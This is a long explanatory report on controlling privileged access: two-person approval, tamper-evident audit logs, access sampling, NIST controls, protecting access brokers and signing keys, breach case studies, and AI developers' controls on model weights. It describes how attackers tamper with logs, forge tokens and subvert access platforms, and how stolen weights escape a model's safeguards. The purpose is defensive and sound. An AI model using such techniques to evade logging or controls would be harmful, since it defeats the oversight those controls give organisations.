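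Requiring two custodians, for example by giving each of them part of the secret, is the strongest of these defences against a single thief or dishonest administrator. But both have to be available. If each of the retailer's four administrators has a 50% chance of answering at three in the morning, the chance of reaching at least two is about 69%. With eight custodians, it is over 96%. The additional four do not need to know about databases, because the administrator does the technical work.

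A company with staff on duty around the clock can more easily follow a rule like the one Google Cloud describes for foundational services than the retailer can.

None of these defences stops the attacker on the administrator's laptop, because the administrator is using the route for a real emergency and her colleagues will confirm it. Microsoft's requirement for a designated secure workstation helps, since she would not use the compromised laptop. Limiting what the emergency account can do also helps. Cloudflare ended most of its outage by restoring an old file and restarting software, and Facebook did so by repairing its network. Neither repair was an obvious reason to export customer data. The retailer could therefore let one administrator restart or roll back the database immediately, but still require a second person before anyone reads the customer table.

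## Recording and reviewing what was done

A company needs three kinds of records to review privileged access, whether it is checking an emergency login the next morning or an ordinary two-hour grant at the end of the quarter. These records usually come from different systems. The access broker records who received each grant, what access it permitted, when it was set to end and who approved it. The server or gateway records the device used in each session and the times of connection and disconnection. The third record lists what the person did while connected, such as restarting a service or reading a table.

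### An approved restart and an unapproved export

Suppose the retailer's order service stops responding, and an engineer gets approval to restart it. Afterwards, the company has these entries:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Grant 881 | Engineer 07 may use the order-admin role from 14:00 to 15:00; purpose RESTART; work order 12346; approved by engineer 12 |
| Session 3107 | Opened under grant 881 from laptop 204 at 14:05; closed at 14:31 |
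| Action at 14:07 | Session 3107; restarted the order service |
| Action at 14:12 | Session 3107; exported the customers table; 412,000 rows |

Suppose a user with properly approved access exports data unrelated to the approved work, and the session ends on time. A reviewer who checked only the grant and the session times would find nothing wrong. The export appears only in the record of actions, and the reviewer needs to compare that record with the grant to see that the export was not part of the approved work.

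Software can make this comparison if every action carries a session number and every session carries a grant number:

```
SELECT a.time, s.user_id, g.purpose, a.operation, a.target
FROM actions a
LEFT JOIN sessions s ON s.id = a.session_id
LEFT JOIN grants g ON g.id = s.grant_id
LEFT JOIN expected e ON e.purpose = g.purpose
  AND e.operation = a.operation AND e.target = a.target
WHERE e.operation IS NULL;
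```

The `expected` table lists the operations that belong to each purpose. The query returns the export because it is not listed under RESTART. It also returns any action whose session has no grant, which could mean someone has bypassed the access broker.

Some of the credentials described earlier can link one record to another. An SSH server logs the identifier in a certificate, so the signing authority can put the grant number in that identifier. A database account created for one lease can also be traced to one person. If three engineers share an account, however, the reviewer has to match its actions to their sessions by time, and could pick the wrong engineer if the clocks differ by a few minutes.

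The purpose of access has to be recorded as a code or reference number, because software cannot reliably compare a phrase such as "fixing orders" with a list of operations. Barrett and colleagues describe how Google attaches bug, ticket or customer case numbers to log entries so that programs can later check whether a support employee opened only the right customer's data.

A mismatch is a reason to ask the engineer for an explanation. She may have saved a copy of the table in case the restart damaged it. The retailer should also ask why a role meant for restarting a service can export customer data at all.

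### Command logs, session recordings and proxy logs

| Method | What it would show of the export | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Command log | That the engineer started a database client | Anything she typed inside the client |
| Session recording | The export command on her screen | The contents of scripts and the work of background programs |
| Proxy log | The operation, the table, the requester and the approver | Anything done through a direct connection |

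The simplest command log is the history file that a Unix shell keeps for its user, but the user can edit it or switch it off. A log kept by the operating system is harder to avoid, but it generally records which programs started, not what they did afterwards.

Session recordings are detailed but slow to review. If 50 engineers each spend two hours a week in privileged sessions, they produce 100 hours of recordings a week, which would take 50 hours to watch at double speed. Reviewers can't always search the text either. Barrett and colleagues point out that output from programs that redraw the whole screen has to be replayed before a person can read it, and that several sessions sharing one SSH connection are hard to separate. Recordings also capture any passwords and customer details that appear on the screen, so the company has to protect them as carefully as the database.

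A safe proxy handles one defined operation at a time, so its log is short and easy to search. Barrett and colleagues consider small, specific interfaces to help auditing more than anything else. As with approvals, a log entry for "run this script" is useful only if it includes the script's hash.

The retailer could use proxy logs for routine changes and record the few remaining interactive sessions. It should also turn on the database's own audit log, which can record the export no matter which program the engineer used.

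### Detecting changes to the log

An engineer with full control of the database server can export a table and then delete the log entry for the export. To prevent this, the server should immediately send each entry to a separate machine that the engineer does not administer. That machine's administrators could still alter the log, but a hash chain helps others detect changes.

A hash function H turns any text into a short value of fixed length. Even a small change to the text produces a different value, and finding another text with the same value is infeasible. For each new entry, the log server computes

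h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)

where h_0 is a fixed starting value. The four events of the engineer's session would give:

- h_1 = H(h_0, "14:05 session 3107 opened")
- h_2 = H(h_1, "14:07 order service restarted")
- h_3 = H(h_2, "14:12 customers exported")
- h_4 = H(h_3, "14:31 session 3107 closed")

If someone changes "customers" to "products" in the third entry, its hash no longer matches h_3. Anyone who recomputes the chain will notice. Deleting the entry also breaks the chain, because h_4 depends on h_3.

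The function H is public, however, so someone who controls the log server can change the third entry and then recompute h_3, h_4 and every later value. The new chain is consistent, and only its different latest value shows the change. Someone outside that person's control, such as an external auditor or a separate team with its own systems, therefore has to hold a copy of the latest value. They can also use the copy to detect whether anyone has cut entries off the end, which leaves a shorter but still valid chain.

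If the log server sends out the latest hash in its chain every ten minutes, an intruder has at most ten minutes to alter an entry undetected. At a common size of 32 bytes, the 144 hashes sent each day take up less than five kilobytes, so storage is no reason to send them less often. The chain cannot restore a deleted entry, so the company also needs a second copy of the log.

A hash chain also cannot show that an event was never logged. If the engineer stops the logging program at 14:11, exports the table and restarts the program at 14:13, the entries before and after the gap still form a valid chain. The company can have each server send a numbered entry every minute and raise an alarm when one is missing. This would reveal the gap, but it would not detect a tampered logging program that keeps sending those entries and omits only the export. An independent record might reveal the omission,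 such as a network equipment log of several gigabytes leaving the database server at 14:12.

### Explaining accesses automatically

The earlier studies of emergency access showed that hospitals have too many log entries for people to read. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, used software to look for a legitimate reason for each access, so that people would need to check only the accesses it could not explain. They used one week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, in which about 12,000 staff accessed the records of 124,000 patients some 4.5 million times. Each log entry contained only the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action.

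The hospital's other tables often contain the reason a user opened a record. If Dr Dave opens Alice's record and the appointments table lists an appointment between them, the appointment explains the access. Fabbri and LeFevre write such explanations as database queries that start from the patient, pass through one or more tables and end at the user who opened the record. An appointment between Alice and Dr Mike does not by itself explain Dr Dave's access, but it does if another table lists both doctors in the same department.

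Fabbri and LeFevre found that simple queries for appointments, visits, documents and repeated access explained 90% of the accesses in the log. Most of these were repeated accesses, in which the user had already opened the same record. Appointments, visits and documents explained only 11% of first accesses, largely because the tables listed the doctor in charge but not the nurses.

They therefore used the first six days of the log to group staff who opened the same patients' records. The groups matched recognisable teams, including the cancer centre and psychiatric care. A patient's appointment with one member of a group could then explain why another member opened that patient's record. With this addition, the queries explained over 94% of all accesses on the seventh day.

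This is a large reduction, but at that rate up to 39,000 accesses would still be unexplained on an average day. The 94% also includes repeated access, so if an employee looks up a neighbour on Monday, that counts as an explanation for looking again on Tuesday.

An explained access may still be improper. To estimate how often the queries wrongly explain an access, Fabbri and LeFevre added an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random user with a random patient. When the queries used broad groups, more than 90% of the first accesses they explained were real. This share fell to 66% when Fabbri and LeFevre added records of tests and medication, which gave the fake accesses more chances to match something. Real snooping is harder to detect than these random pairs because people tend to look up those they know. If a nurse read the record of a colleague being treated in her own clinic,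 the queries would probably explain the access.

Later work has not settled how much misuse the method misses. Fabbri and LeFevre (2012), in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, added patients' diagnoses as a source of explanations. Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), a summary of a company formed from this research, claims that the company filters out 95–99% of accesses. The company has an interest in reporting a high figure, which is good only if few of the filtered accesses are improper. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, a later paper on a different detection method, notes that tests on real audit logs are rare.

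A hospital can also search for suspicious links between staff and the patients whose records they open. According to UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record*, the hospital group's software combines personnel data with access logs to identify staff who open the records of co-workers, relatives, neighbours or prominent people. This could flag the nurse whose access had a plausible clinical explanation.

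The retailer could look for explanations in its work orders, monitoring alerts and on-call rota. An alert about the order service would explain the restart but not the export. The retailer should not accept earlier access as an explanation, since a dishonest administrator could then use the first export to excuse every later one. It should also expect many unexplained accesses to be harmless. At Michigan, the departments with the most unexplained accesses included that of the nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital, and database administrators also work for many teams.

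Google leaves the review of emergency access to each team, but Barrett and colleagues explain that it usually centralises the search for intruders. An attacker may move between teams' systems, and each team may see only one or two odd events, which a central group can connect. The central group can also set up alarms that few employees know about, which are harder for an insider to avoid.

### Access by a cloud provider's staff

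If the retailer keeps its database with a cloud provider, the provider's administrators may be able to reach it too. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency* explains that Access Transparency gives customers a log of what Google's staff do with their data, while the separate Cloud Audit Logs cover the customer's own staff. Customers can also refuse Google's staff access through Access Approval, described earlier.

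Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* includes a sample entry for an employee who read a stored file. The entry lists the file, the time, the type of operation and the customer's support case number. It also lists the employee's job category, employer and country, but not their name. One field links the entry to the customer's approval, and another holds an event number shared by every access with the same justification. If a retailer asked for help with its product photographs and the entries with the event number for that request include a payroll file, the retailer can ask Google why.

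In the entries, the label "DATA_READ" means the employee had permission to read customer data, but does not confirm that she read any. The job title "Support Agent" means the user was an AI support agent.

Google signs each Access Approval request cryptographically. Access stays blocked if the customer does not respond. An approval ends when it expires or when the support case closes, and the customer can revoke it sooner.

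The outage exception mentioned earlier works through automatic approval, which the log records. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, Google disables automatic approval for customers of two products with stricter controls on data access, EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications and Sovereign Controls by Partners. Those customers can still refuse access during an outage, but they risk a longer outage.

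Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists cases that produce no Access Transparency log entry, including access that the law forbids Google to disclose and access by Google's standard automated systems, whose code several people have reviewed. If a customer gives a Google employee access through the customer's own permission settings, Cloud Audit Logs record the activity instead, provided they are enabled.

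According to Google Cloud's *Supported services*, support staff may also be able to view the text of a query in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, without creating a log entry, although viewing the results does create one. This gap may matter to the retailer, because a query for one customer can contain that customer's email address.

Google writes these access logs itself, so a customer cannot use them to prove that no entries are missing. A customer who holds the encryption key outside Google can partly check the logs. A Google Cloud service supplies a justification each time someone uses such a key to decrypt data, and the customer can compare those uses with the logs.

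### What a sample of 25 can find

Suppose the retailer issued 2,000 grants last year, and engineers misused four of them. An auditor picks 25 grants at random and examines them. The chance that at least one of the four is in the sample is

1 − C(1996, 25) / C(2000, 25) ≈ 1 − (1 − 25/2000)^4 ≈ 4.9%

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need a sample of about 1,050, more than half of all the grants.

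Even that assumes the auditor recognises misuse when he sees it. If he recognises it half the time, his chance of detecting misuse by examining 1,050 grants falls to about 71%. Examining all 2,000 would raise it only to 94%.

A sample of 25 grants is much better at showing whether a control works than at detecting misuse. If 10% of grants lacked the required approval, the sample would include at least one of them 93% of the time. If the auditor finds no failures, he can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 11%. He can reasonably report that grants usually have the required approval, but he has almost no evidence about whether anyone misused their access.

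The company should narrow the search for misuse before anyone starts reading. Suppose software finds 100 grants under which someone exported data, including three of the four misused grants. A random sample of 25 would include at least one misused grant 58% of the time, and a reviewer could realistically read all 100.

An auditor who samples from the list of grants can check whether each one was approved and ended on time, but will not find sessions that had no grant. To find those, the auditor has to start with the server's list of logins and look for the grant that authorized each one.

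### The NIST controls and what an auditor asks to see

Many auditors work from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue usually called SP 800-53. In it, AC stands for access control and AU for audit and accountability. The latest release, 5.2.0, mainly concerns software updates and patches (NIST, 2025). RAND, a research organisation, has also adapted the catalogue for AI.

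| Control | What it requires | What an auditor can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2(2) | Automatic removal or disabling of temporary and emergency accounts after a set period | Creation and removal times for recent accounts |
| AC-3(2) | Two authorised people for chosen commands | A demonstration that one person cannot run such a command alone |
| AC-6(7) | Review of users' privileges | The last review and the access it removed |
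| AC-6(9) | Logging of privileged functions | A harmless privileged command, and its entry in the log |
| AU-9(2) and (3) | Storage of audit records on a separate system, and cryptographic protection | The location of the log, and an independent copy of the latest hash |
| AU-9(4) | Management of logging by only some privileged users | The list of log administrators, compared with the list of people they audit |
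| AU-9(5) | Two people to move or delete chosen audit records | An attempt by one administrator to delete a test record |

The organisation sets many of the details itself. For example, it fills in the period before removal in the text of AC-2(2), reproduced in STIGViewer's *Automated Temporary and Emergency Account Management*. A company that wrote "365 days" could leave temporary accounts open for a year without breaking its own rule. An auditor should therefore ask why the company chose the period, as well as whether it keeps to it.

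NIST also uses "emergency account" differently from Microsoft. In NIST's usage, reproduced by STIGViewer, the term means a short-lived account that a company creates during a crisis. An account kept permanently for use when the network is down is an "account of last resort", and the removal rule does not apply to it. An auditor who confused the two might tell the retailer to delete the account whose key it keeps in a safe.

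G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces NIST's advice that organisations using two-person approval consider rotating the approvers. Rotation makes it harder for a dishonest engineer to rely on one accomplice. NIST also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring a second person when someone must respond immediately.

CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* explains that the control exists because people who are subject to an audit may be able to stop the logging or change the records. The retailer's four database administrators should therefore not run the log server, though this is difficult if only they know how. An outside provider could run it, or a manager could give the second approval needed for deletions. Open Security Architecture notes that the current revision of AU-9 also requires an alert when the organisation detects that audit records have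 been accessed, changed or deleted without authorisation.

### Useful measures

An audit once a year leaves a long time for controls to weaken. A company can track a few measures every month:

- **Remaining standing grants:** the number of privileged grants with no end date, counting those held by programs as well as people. Each should have a named owner and a reason, such as emergency use.
- **Unused grants:** the share of approved requests that nobody used to open a session. A high share suggests that people request access in case they need it. The company should also remove eligible access that nobody has activated for months.
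- **Late removals:** the number of grants under which access still worked after the end time, including through an open session, and the longest delay.
- **Unexplained sessions:** the number of privileged sessions that software cannot match to a grant, and how many of them a person has since explained.

The average delay in removing access can hide a few very late removals, which the longest delay would show. If the system removes access on time for 1,990 grants but is 30 hours late for the other ten, the average delay across all 2,000 is only nine minutes.

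A count of zero unexplained sessions also needs checking, because the software may not be receiving all the logins. The security team can test this by opening a harmless session outside the normal route, without warning the people who watch the log. If the session does not appear in the next count, some part of the logging or matching has failed.

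## Protecting the system that issues access

If the retailer adopts the controls described so far, its four database administrators will hold no permanent privileges in their ordinary work, but the access broker still will. The broker has to issue database credentials at any hour, so it permanently holds a signing key or a powerful database account. An intruder who takes over the broker can issue himself a new two-hour credential whenever the last one expires, without approval, so he doesn't need to steal one from an administrator.

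### From the root key to the administrator's certificate

Suppose the retailer runs its own certificate authority with two levels of keys. A root key, which staff use a few times a year, certifies a signing key, which the broker uses every day to issue short-lived certificates. To get a certificate, the administrator logs in through the identity provider, and the broker checks her request against a policy file. At least one person has permanent power over each part of this chain.

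| Part of the chain | What an intruder could do with it | Who has permanent power over it |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | Certify a signing key of his own | The root key's custodians |
| Signing key | Sign a certificate in anyone's name | The broker |
| Identity provider | Log in as any employee | Its senior administrators |
| Policy file | Make his own account eligible, without approval | Anyone who can change the file |
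| The broker's machine | Read its memory or replace its software | System, virtual machine and backup administrators |
| List of trusted keys on each server | Add a key of his own | Anyone who can configure the servers |

SSH certificates do not support two levels of signing keys, so anyone who can edit a server's list of trusted signing keys has the same power as the holder of a root key. Shortening the administrator's certificate from two hours to ten minutes does not reduce the power of anyone listed in this table.

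### Hardware modules and an offline root

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that creates a key internally and signs with it on request, without releasing it. If the module holds the broker's signing key, an intruder on the broker cannot copy the key, but he can request signatures for as long as he has access. The module normally signs whatever it receives, so he could also get a certificate valid for ten years. The retailer should therefore replace the signing key after any intrusion into the broker, even if nobody could have copied it.

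Some modules keep their own log of signatures, which the retailer can compare with the broker's log. If the module signed 1,012 certificates in a day and the broker recorded 1,000 grants, the retailer needs to account for the 12 extra certificates.

The root key can stay in a safe, on a device with no network connection. If someone steals the signing key, the custodians use the root key to certify a replacement. The servers will still accept the stolen key until its certificate expires or they receive an order to refuse it. A 30-day certificate limits that period, but the custodians have to take out the root key about 12 times a year, and each use gives someone a chance to misuse or damage it.

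### Policy files and the broker's administrators

A policy file can be very short. This one, in the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, covers the retailer's production database:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
  "db-admins" in input.groups
  input.role == "orders-prod"
  input.hours <= 2
  input.approver != input.requester
}
```

Deleting the last condition would let administrators approve their own requests, and changing 2 to 2000 would let them keep the role for almost 12 weeks. Barrett and colleagues expect such policies to become some of a company's most security-sensitive configuration.

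A second person should therefore review every change, and software should test it with requests the policy must refuse, such as one for 2,000 hours of access. Barrett and colleagues also recommend signing a configuration file separately from the tool that delivers it, so that an intruder who controls the tool cannot install their own file. If the retailer signs its policy this way, the broker should also refuse older versions. Otherwise, the intruder could reinstall an older, looser policy whose signature is still valid.

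The broker also needs a separate administrative domain, with its own administrator accounts and preferably its own machines. A help desk employee who can reset a broker administrator's password can take over the broker, and so can anyone who can restore an old backup of the broker's disk. The retailer is too small for a separate team, but it could appoint two people outside the database group and require both of them for any change.

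### Splitting a key among five custodians

The retailer can also split the root key so that no custodian can use it alone. Under a *k*-of-*n* scheme, *n* people each hold a share, and any *k* of them can rebuild the secret. The usual method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the secret in a polynomial.

For a 3-of-5 split of the number 42, software picks two random numbers, say 17 and 5, and computes

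f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x² (mod 101)

where "mod 101" means the remainder after division by 101. The five custodians receive f(1) = 64, f(2) = 96, f(3) = 37, f(4) = 89 and f(5) = 50. Any three points determine the curve and therefore f(0), which is the secret. With the first three shares, the calculation is

f(0) = 3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 37 = −59, which is 42 (mod 101).

Two custodians learn nothing about the secret by combining their shares. If they hold 64 and 96, each possible value of the third share leads to a different secret, so all 101 secrets remain equally likely. Real keys need a much larger prime than 101.

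Suppose that in a given year each custodian has a 10% chance of losing a share and a 5% chance of misusing it or letting a thief copy it, independently of the others. With a 3-of-5 split, the company loses the key only if at least three shares disappear, and a group can misuse it only if it has at least three shares. For a probability *p* per custodian, the chance of three or more is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

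| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 10% | 5% |
| Five custodians, each with a full copy | 0.001% | 23% |
| Any three of five | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| All five needed | 41% | 0.00003% |

The 3-of-5 split beats a single custodian on both counts, but only if the custodians' failures are independent. If three of them keep their shares in the same online password vault, a thief needs to break into only that vault. When a custodian leaves, the company has to change the key rather than just issue new shares of it, because any three old shares can still rebuild the same key.

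Rebuilding the key also creates a risk, because the complete key then exists on one machine, where malware could copy it. Some newer schemes avoid this by having the custodians sign jointly without assembling the key.

By default, Vault splits its unsealing secret into five shares, and custodians must enter any three of them after a restart before it can issue credentials. If each custodian has a 50% chance of answering the phone at night, the chance of reaching at least three is also 50%. Many companies therefore let a cloud key service unseal Vault automatically, which gives whoever controls that service permanent power to unseal it. Once Vault is running, it issues credentials without the custodians' involvement, so splitting the secret does nothing to stop an intruder who takes it over then.

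### The Microsoft signing key, 2023

In May and June 2023, an espionage group that investigators link to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. It downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board found that the group had forged login tokens with a stolen Microsoft signing key (*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, 2024).

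Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced keys of this type by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no automatic alert for old keys. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens let it open business and government mailboxes too.

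Replacing the signing key would have helped, but shorter-lived user tokens would not, because the group could forge another whenever one expired. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept up manual replacement, automated it or set alerts for ageing keys. The Board suggests automatic replacement as often as monthly. However, Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and could not establish how or when the group got the key, so nobody knows whether the group could have stolen the next one too.

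A more direct defence on the Board's list is to record every token when it is issued and check the record each time a token is used. A forged token has no entry, so the service refuses it even if nobody has noticed that the key was stolen. Google redesigned its identity system to rely on recorded tokens as far as possible. The method does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins. It also would not stop an intruder who controls the issuing service, because the intruder's tokens would be on record.

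The Board also recommends tokens bound to a key or a request, including the DPoP standard described earlier. Binding protects against copied tokens, which some victims spent a lot of time investigating. It would probably have done little against this group, because anyone with the signing key can forge a token bound to their own key.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, through an alert it had written for a log available only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft lacked the records to trace the theft. The Board wants cloud providers to keep logs of access to signing keys for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

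### The US Treasury and BeyondTrust, 2024

BeyondTrust sells remote support and privileged access software. In a letter to the Senate banking committee, the U.S. Treasury Department (2024) reported that BeyondTrust had told it on 8 December 2024 that an attacker had stolen a key used to secure a remote support service. The attacker used the key to override the service's security and reach Treasury workstations and unclassified documents. The Treasury attributed the attack to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

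The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) reports BeyondTrust's own finding that the attacker exploited an unknown flaw in another company's application to reach a system in one of BeyondTrust's AWS accounts. From that system, the attacker obtained an infrastructure API key, a credential used by software, that worked on a separate AWS account. The attacker then used the key to reset local application passwords and get into the support systems of 17 customers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attackers also exploited command-injection flaws, which let an attacker insert system commands into ordinary input.

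Shorter-lived credentials for the Treasury's support staff would not have stopped an attacker who could reset passwords. A short-lived API key would have helped only if the attacker could not fetch the next one from the same place. An API key that could not be used to reset passwords would have limited the attacker more. BeyondTrust had separated its AWS accounts, but the separation failed because a system in one account could be used to get a key to the other. A company that sets up a separate domain for its broker should search its other systems for keys to that domain.

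### Flaws in Vault and Conjur, 2025

In August 2025, researchers from the start-up Cyata disclosed 14 flaws in Vault and a similar product, CyberArk's Conjur, according to Computer Weekly's *Black Hat USA* (2025). SecurityWeek reported that nine of them were in Vault. These were research findings, not known breaches, and the main problem was defective software rather than a stolen key.

HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-14* (2025) describes a Vault flaw that could let an operator with permission to configure audit logging run code on the host machine. The operator could choose where Vault wrote its log and what text began each line. This made it possible to write a log file that was also a working program and register it as a plugin, which Vault would then run. Running a plugin requires the file's hash, but the operator might be able to calculate it by reproducing the log's exact contents. HashiCorp's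 fix disables the custom text by default and keeps logs out of the plugin directory.

HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-13* (2025) describes how an operator who managed identities could raise a token to root, Vault's highest level of privilege, for the rest of the token's lifetime. Short-lived tokens would have helped a little, but the operator could have raised the next token too, or used the first to create another way in.

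Only an operator who already had considerable privileges in Vault's top-level administrative area could exploit either flaw. HashiCorp's managed service was not vulnerable, because its customers' operators work in a restricted area without that access. This is good evidence for separating administrative duties, since the restriction protected against flaws that nobody had yet discovered.

Conjur's flaws were more dangerous. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium warned that an attacker could combine them to run code without a password or token. Limits on users' credentials would not help against such an attack, but prompt patching would, and so would a network that keeps outsiders from reaching the broker. In *Addressing recent vulnerabilities and our commitment to security*, Beardmore (2025) wrote for CyberArk that the company knew of no attacks using the flaws.

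### Weaknesses that testers report

Many companies build their own platforms for production access, and these get less outside scrutiny than Vault does. *Testing Zero Touch Production Platforms and Safe Proxies*, by the security testing firm Doyensec, lists the problems the firm's testers find most often but doesn't give their frequencies. Operations teams usually drive the development of these platforms, and Doyensec believes they put preventing outages ahead of keeping data confidential.

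Several of the weaknesses let an attacker change the access rules or choose weaker ones. If engineers can edit the list of authorised people through the platform, an intruder with an engineer's account can add himself. A rule for one service may override a stricter company-wide rule, or the command-line tool may run fewer checks than the programming interface. The platform may also approve a command by name without examining its arguments, even though these can make a harmless command destructive.

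Other attacks involve false or missing information. An attacker may forge or suppress the chat messages through which colleagues approve commands. If a safety rule limits how many servers can be down at once, the attacker can fake replies from servers that are down so that the platform allows more reboots.

### One broker or many scattered keys

Avirneni, who advocates brokers, concedes that a compromised or misconfigured broker becomes a single point of failure. But without one, teams load permanent keys into automated jobs, where copies can remain in logs and caches, and they use the same secret for testing and production. Avirneni offers no measurements, so which approach is safer depends on how well a company can protect its broker.

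Suppose a company has 200 permanent keys, each of which opens one system and has a 1% chance of theft in a year. The chance that someone steals at least one is 87%, and the company can expect thieves to get into two systems a year. If a broker replaces all 200 keys and also has a 1% chance of compromise, the expected number is still two, but breaches are rarer and each one exposes all 200 systems. If the company can reduce the broker's risk to 0.1%, the expected number falls to 0.2.

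That reduction is plausible, because a company can afford hardware modules, reviewed policies and constant monitoring for one system but not for 200 keys that it may not be able to find. A broker might well be worse than the scattered keys if it sits on an ordinary server and the usual administrators run it from their usual accounts.

A company can also limit the damage by running more than one broker. Avirneni describes placing a broker beside each job or cluster, which requires more maintenance and gives a poorer overview. The retailer could use one broker for the customer database and a second for everything else, each with its own signing key. If the two brokers had different administrators, an intruder who took over the second could not issue credentials for customer data.

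## What AI developers and standards say about access to model weights

An AI developer cannot revoke stolen model weights. A company whose signing key is stolen can replace the key and configure its servers to refuse the old one, but a stolen copy of the weights works as well as the original, and the thief can run it on their own machines, where the developer can neither see it nor switch it off.

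Stolen model weights, like a retailer's stolen customer table, can't be recalled. The table gradually becomes less useful as customers move house and change their passwords, and the weights lose value as better models appear. Until then, the thief has the complete product. He needs suitable hardware and software to run it but has avoided the cost of training it.

Someone who steals a model's weights can also escape many of its safeguards. Developers commonly run other programs alongside a model to block dangerous requests and detect misuse. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on how the company protects its Claude models, explains that a thief could avoid these checks by running the model elsewhere. According to the company policy quoted in the report, further training can probably remove a model's built-in safeguards without much difficulty.

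A two-hour limit on access to model weights helps little if a thief can finish copying them in that time, because nearly all the damage comes from the first complete copy. An intruder in the retailer's database, by contrast, can do more damage the longer he stays, because new orders and customers keep arriving.

Weights are also hard to lock away because the machines that answer users' questions need them in memory all the time, whereas a root key can stay in a safe for most of the year. A popular model runs on many machines in many data centres, some of which belong to other companies.

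### Anthropic's two-party control

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these protections and described the step as a precaution. The security measures include more than 100 new controls, one of which governs employees' access to the model's weights.

An Anthropic employee who needs the weights must identify herself with a physical security key, give a justification and get authorisation from a second person at the time of the request. Her permission ends automatically after a limited period. Anthropic expects these controls to reduce the chance that a thief who takes over one account can reach the weights. It also expects monitoring to be easier because the security team has fewer periods of access to watch.

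This is just-in-time access with two-person approval. The physical key protects against fake login pages, which can capture six-digit codes. But Anthropic does not say how long permission lasts, how many people can request it, or what the second person needs to know about the work. It lists session timeouts among its other controls but does not say whether an open session closes when the permission ends.

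The rule applies to employees, but training jobs and the servers that run the model have to read the weights without human approval each time. An engineer who could change that software might reach the weights indirectly, so Anthropic requires additional reviews for some code changes, cryptographic signatures on all changes to the most sensitive repositories, and a designated team to own critical parts of the code. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files.

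Anthropic also says that it is still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, but does not say how many remain. Even one could matter if it lets a thief reach the weights.

### OpenAI's AccessManager

A year earlier, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described a similar internal system called AccessManager, through which researchers and engineers request permissions. A policy for each resource determines who can approve a request. Access to storage that contains model weights requires "multi-party approval", and grants for sensitive resources expire after a set period unless renewed.

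OpenAI does not say whether a renewal needs the same approvals as the original request. If it does, approvers can check at each renewal whether the researcher still needs the weights, but if she can renew the grant alone, she effectively has standing access.

OpenAI also connected its GPT-4 model to AccessManager to discourage people from requesting broader roles than they need. A user searches for a resource, and the model suggests a specific role that gives access to it. The user can reject a poor suggestion, and so can the approvers when the policy requires approval.

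OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document, is the safety framework that OpenAI publishes under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It is also OpenAI's public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires the summary to cover how OpenAI protects its models from cyberattack and assesses their risks.

For unreleased weights, OpenAI's framework lists encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls such as multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging. It does not mention expiring access, but OpenAI says the list is not exhaustive, so AccessManager's time limits may well still apply.

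OpenAI promises to reassess the framework at least once a year and to publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. Outsiders should therefore find out if OpenAI drops multi-party approval from the list, but wouldn't if its staff stopped applying it.

### RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft

A 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights provides a scale for judging which attackers a given set of controls can stop, which neither company's account does. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to that summary, the report identifies 38 ways to attack, estimates which kinds of attacker could use each one, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations.

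Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces the report's list of attacks that work through people, including bribery, extortion, getting an accomplice hired and using access that the organisation has approved. A time limit does little against these attacks, as with any dishonest insider, but requiring a second approver means a briber must corrupt or deceive two people.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for reaching the middle security level, adapted from the NIST catalogue. They address 31 highly feasible types of attack by organised criminals and insiders, and RAND designed them for a company to introduce within six to 12 months.

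Another RAND list, which covers AI systems more generally, includes encrypting weights, allowing only authorised staff to reach them, and restricting access by role and privilege. These controls don't limit how long access lasts, so a developer could follow them all and still give an engineer permanent access through a narrow role.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is a preliminary draft of a standard for the highest security level. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with state backing and a budget of up to $1 billion.

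The draft places weights in isolated systems called weight enclaves, where nobody may write and run code interactively. Programmers have to test and sign all code before it can run there. An intruder would therefore have no open-ended shell and would have to get malicious code through testing and signing.

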